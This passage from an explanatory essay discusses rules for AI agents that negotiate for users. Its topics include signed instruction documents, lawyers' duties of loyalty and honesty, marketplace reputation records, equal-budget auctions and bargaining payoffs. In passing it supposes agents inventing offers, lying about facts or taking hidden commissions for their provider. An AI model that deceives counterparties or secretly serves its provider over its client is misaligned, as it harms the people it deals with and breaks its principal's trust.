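Anthropic is looking for rules for agents that negotiate, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, the company has asked law firms how lawyers represent a client while honouring fair outcomes. It is considering how often agents should check in and how far they should trust other AI systems. It has also explored giving agents a digitally signed document that verifies the user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment, and it may not release such a system.

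Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares the document with a mandate in French law, which gives a representative certain powers and forbids them to exceed those powers. A digital signature would also show the other side that nobody had altered the document. Nadia and Tom could use one to prove that their agents were following the agreement about the valuer.

Signed instructions can make agents tougher as well as gentler. Nadia could sign an order not to accept less than $180, which would give her the kind of commitment Schelling described. But she could also sign a new order at any time, or show different orders to different buyers. To prevent this, a marketplace could register one set of instructions per sale and refuse changes until the sale closes.

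The document doesn't have to show everything. Lena could keep her highest acceptable rent private but show that her agent may not invent offers. Suppose her landlord would cut the rent by $40 if he were sure she had found a cheaper flat. If half the agents that say this are lying, he may cut it by only $20. With a signed ban on lying that her provider enforces, Lena could get the full $40, even if no other tenant had one. But a signed promise never to hold out for a better deal would encourage him to offer a smaller cut.

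### Duties to the client and to the other side

The law already regulates people who act for others. Under a *duty of loyalty*, a representative must act for the client's benefit in the matters they handle. They may not take secret commissions, use the client's confidential information for their own gain, or work for the other side without the client's consent. Some AI products already fall under such rules. NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027* describes an AI investment adviser that, according to its broker, M1, is legally required to act in the client's best interest.

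This duty deals with agents that serve their provider, but it doesn't protect the other party in a negotiation. American lawyers also owe that party a few duties, which the American Bar Association sets out in its Model Rules. They may not lie about important facts, use tactics that serve only to embarrass, delay or burden someone, or bypass an opposing lawyer to talk to that lawyer's client. They may keep quiet about the lowest offer their own client would accept, and even bluff about it. They have no general duty to ensure the other side gets a fair deal. The client decides whether to settle, which in effect requires the lawyer to check in before agreeing to a settlement.

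Under similar rules, Lena's agent could not falsely claim that she had found a cheaper flat or send her landlord 500 messages overnight to wear him down. It could still threaten that she would leave, if she was willing to do so. Such rules would prevent some of the worst conduct while allowing ordinary tough bargaining.

A rule that agents must "bargain fairly" would go further, but it would be as hard to enforce as a promise to cooperate in a lawsuit. AI agents have one advantage over lawyers, because they can keep a complete transcript, which makes a lie easier to prove but won't settle whether a threat was excessive. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter lying. If a lie gains $20 and an inspector checks one negotiation in 50, lying is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than $1,000.

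According to Realtid, Anthropic points out in its report on Project Swap that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers have to pass exams. Anthropic suggests that AI agents may need similar certification.

The duty to seek the best price works for shares because one share in a company is as good as another. If it applied to Nadia's bicycle, it could make narrowing a legal requirement, since an agent that sold to a student for $130 might be in breach unless Nadia had permitted it. The duty needs updating even for shares. Mondaq's *FINRA Requests Industry Input On The Future Of Best Execution* (2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, asked in July for comments on its guidance, including on the effects of generative AI.

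### Auctions and boundaries

A marketplace can enforce rules by deciding who may trade there. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which a marketplace gives an agent a signed record of its past conduct, which the next buyer's agent checks before agreeing to trade. Regulators could cancel the records of agents that break the rules, or even make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents.

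The paper also proposes auctions in which everyone's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. Suppose Lena and Tom each have 100 credits and want the same holiday flat for the same week. It is worth 60 credits to Lena and 30 to Tom. Lena's agent gets the flat and pays Tom's agent 25 credits for giving way. Lena now has the flat and 75 credits, worth 135 to her, while Tom has 125 credits. Neither would want to swap, so the result passes what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the *envy test*, in which nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Tomašev and colleagues use this test as their standard of fairness.

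Equal budgets prevent a rich user from outbidding everyone, but they don't make agents equally skilled. An agent that guessed how little Tom wanted the flat might get it for 15 credits. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that people without agents would need some other arrangement. The system must also check that each account belongs to a different person, because someone who registered ten agents would start with 1,000 credits.

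The budgets stay equal only if people can't buy credits with ordinary money, so the market needs a boundary. Tomašev and colleagues call a market *permeable* when money can easily move between it and the rest of the economy, and events in one can easily affect the other. A boundary can also stop a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading. But no single company or user controls how permeable the agent economy as a whole is. If one marketplace requires equal budgets, a wealthy buyer can offer the flat's owner dollars elsewhere, and both may gain.

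### How many people have to take part

In the earlier example, two soft agents take $50 each, a hard agent takes $70 from a soft one and leaves $30, and two hard agents average $20 each. Suppose some users switch to *conditional* agents, which are soft with each other and hard with hard agents. A conditional agent earns $50 from its own kind and $20 from hard agents, while a hard agent earns $20 from either kind. Conditional agents therefore do better than hard ones even when they are rare, provided they can recognise each other. Their recognition doesn't have to be perfect. In a market of conditional agents that misjudged their opponents 10% of the time, those agents would average about $49.70 and a lone hard agent would average $25.

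Resisting a hard agent earns $20 and giving in earns $30, so users may switch to soft agents and leave the resisting to others. Hard agents can then profit from the soft ones. Able and Baker don't have this problem, because disclosing to an opponent who hides earns $15, while hiding in return earns $35. Conditional restraint is therefore most stable where giving in earns less than resisting.

The measures differ in how many people must adopt them before they work:

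| Measure | Who has to adopt it | Who gains by breaking it while others comply |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating only with cooperative agents | One user can start | Hardly anyone, if agents recognise each other and resist hard ones |
| A signed ban on lying | One user or provider | A liar, until somebody checks |
| A duty of loyalty | One provider | A provider that takes hidden commissions |
| Broader benchmarks | One tester, if users follow its rankings | A provider that neglects whatever the tester still can't measure |
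| A valuer who settles clashes | Both sides of a deal | A user who secretly tells the agent about the valuer |
| Collecting offers for an hour before choosing | One marketplace | No buyer inside it, though sellers in a hurry may leave |
| Equal-budget auctions | Nearly everyone who wants the same things | Wealthy buyers who trade elsewhere |
| A limit on tough bargaining | Nearly everyone | Anyone whose agent meets moderate ones |

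Measures that work even when only one person adopts them mostly help that person or someone they deal with. Outsiders, such as a family living on a street that a diesel lorry uses as a detour, have nothing to offer in return for protection. Protecting them takes a rule that binds everyone, or a right to compensation that somebody will enforce.

### Who sets the rules

Someone also has to make any rule that applies to everyone. Baronchelli starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim in *Leviathan* that a representative acting within their authority binds the person they represent. Lena is therefore bound by the lease her agent agrees to, but she never authorised the standard terms that limit what the agent can get.

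Baronchelli thinks Hobbes's remedy for disorder, a single ruler, is less likely than a few platforms each governing their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide powers among different institutions, as existing markets do. Clubic reports that France's competition authority has called for open standards in commerce between agents, so that no dominant company can write the rules alone.

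Baronchelli's own test is whether a person harmed by the combined result of many agents' deals can reach someone with the power to fix it. If a tenant can't afford the two-month deposit that other people's agents have made normal, her landlord can say he is only asking for the usual terms, and each provider can show that its agents followed their instructions. So she needs a regulator or court that can examine the terms themselves.
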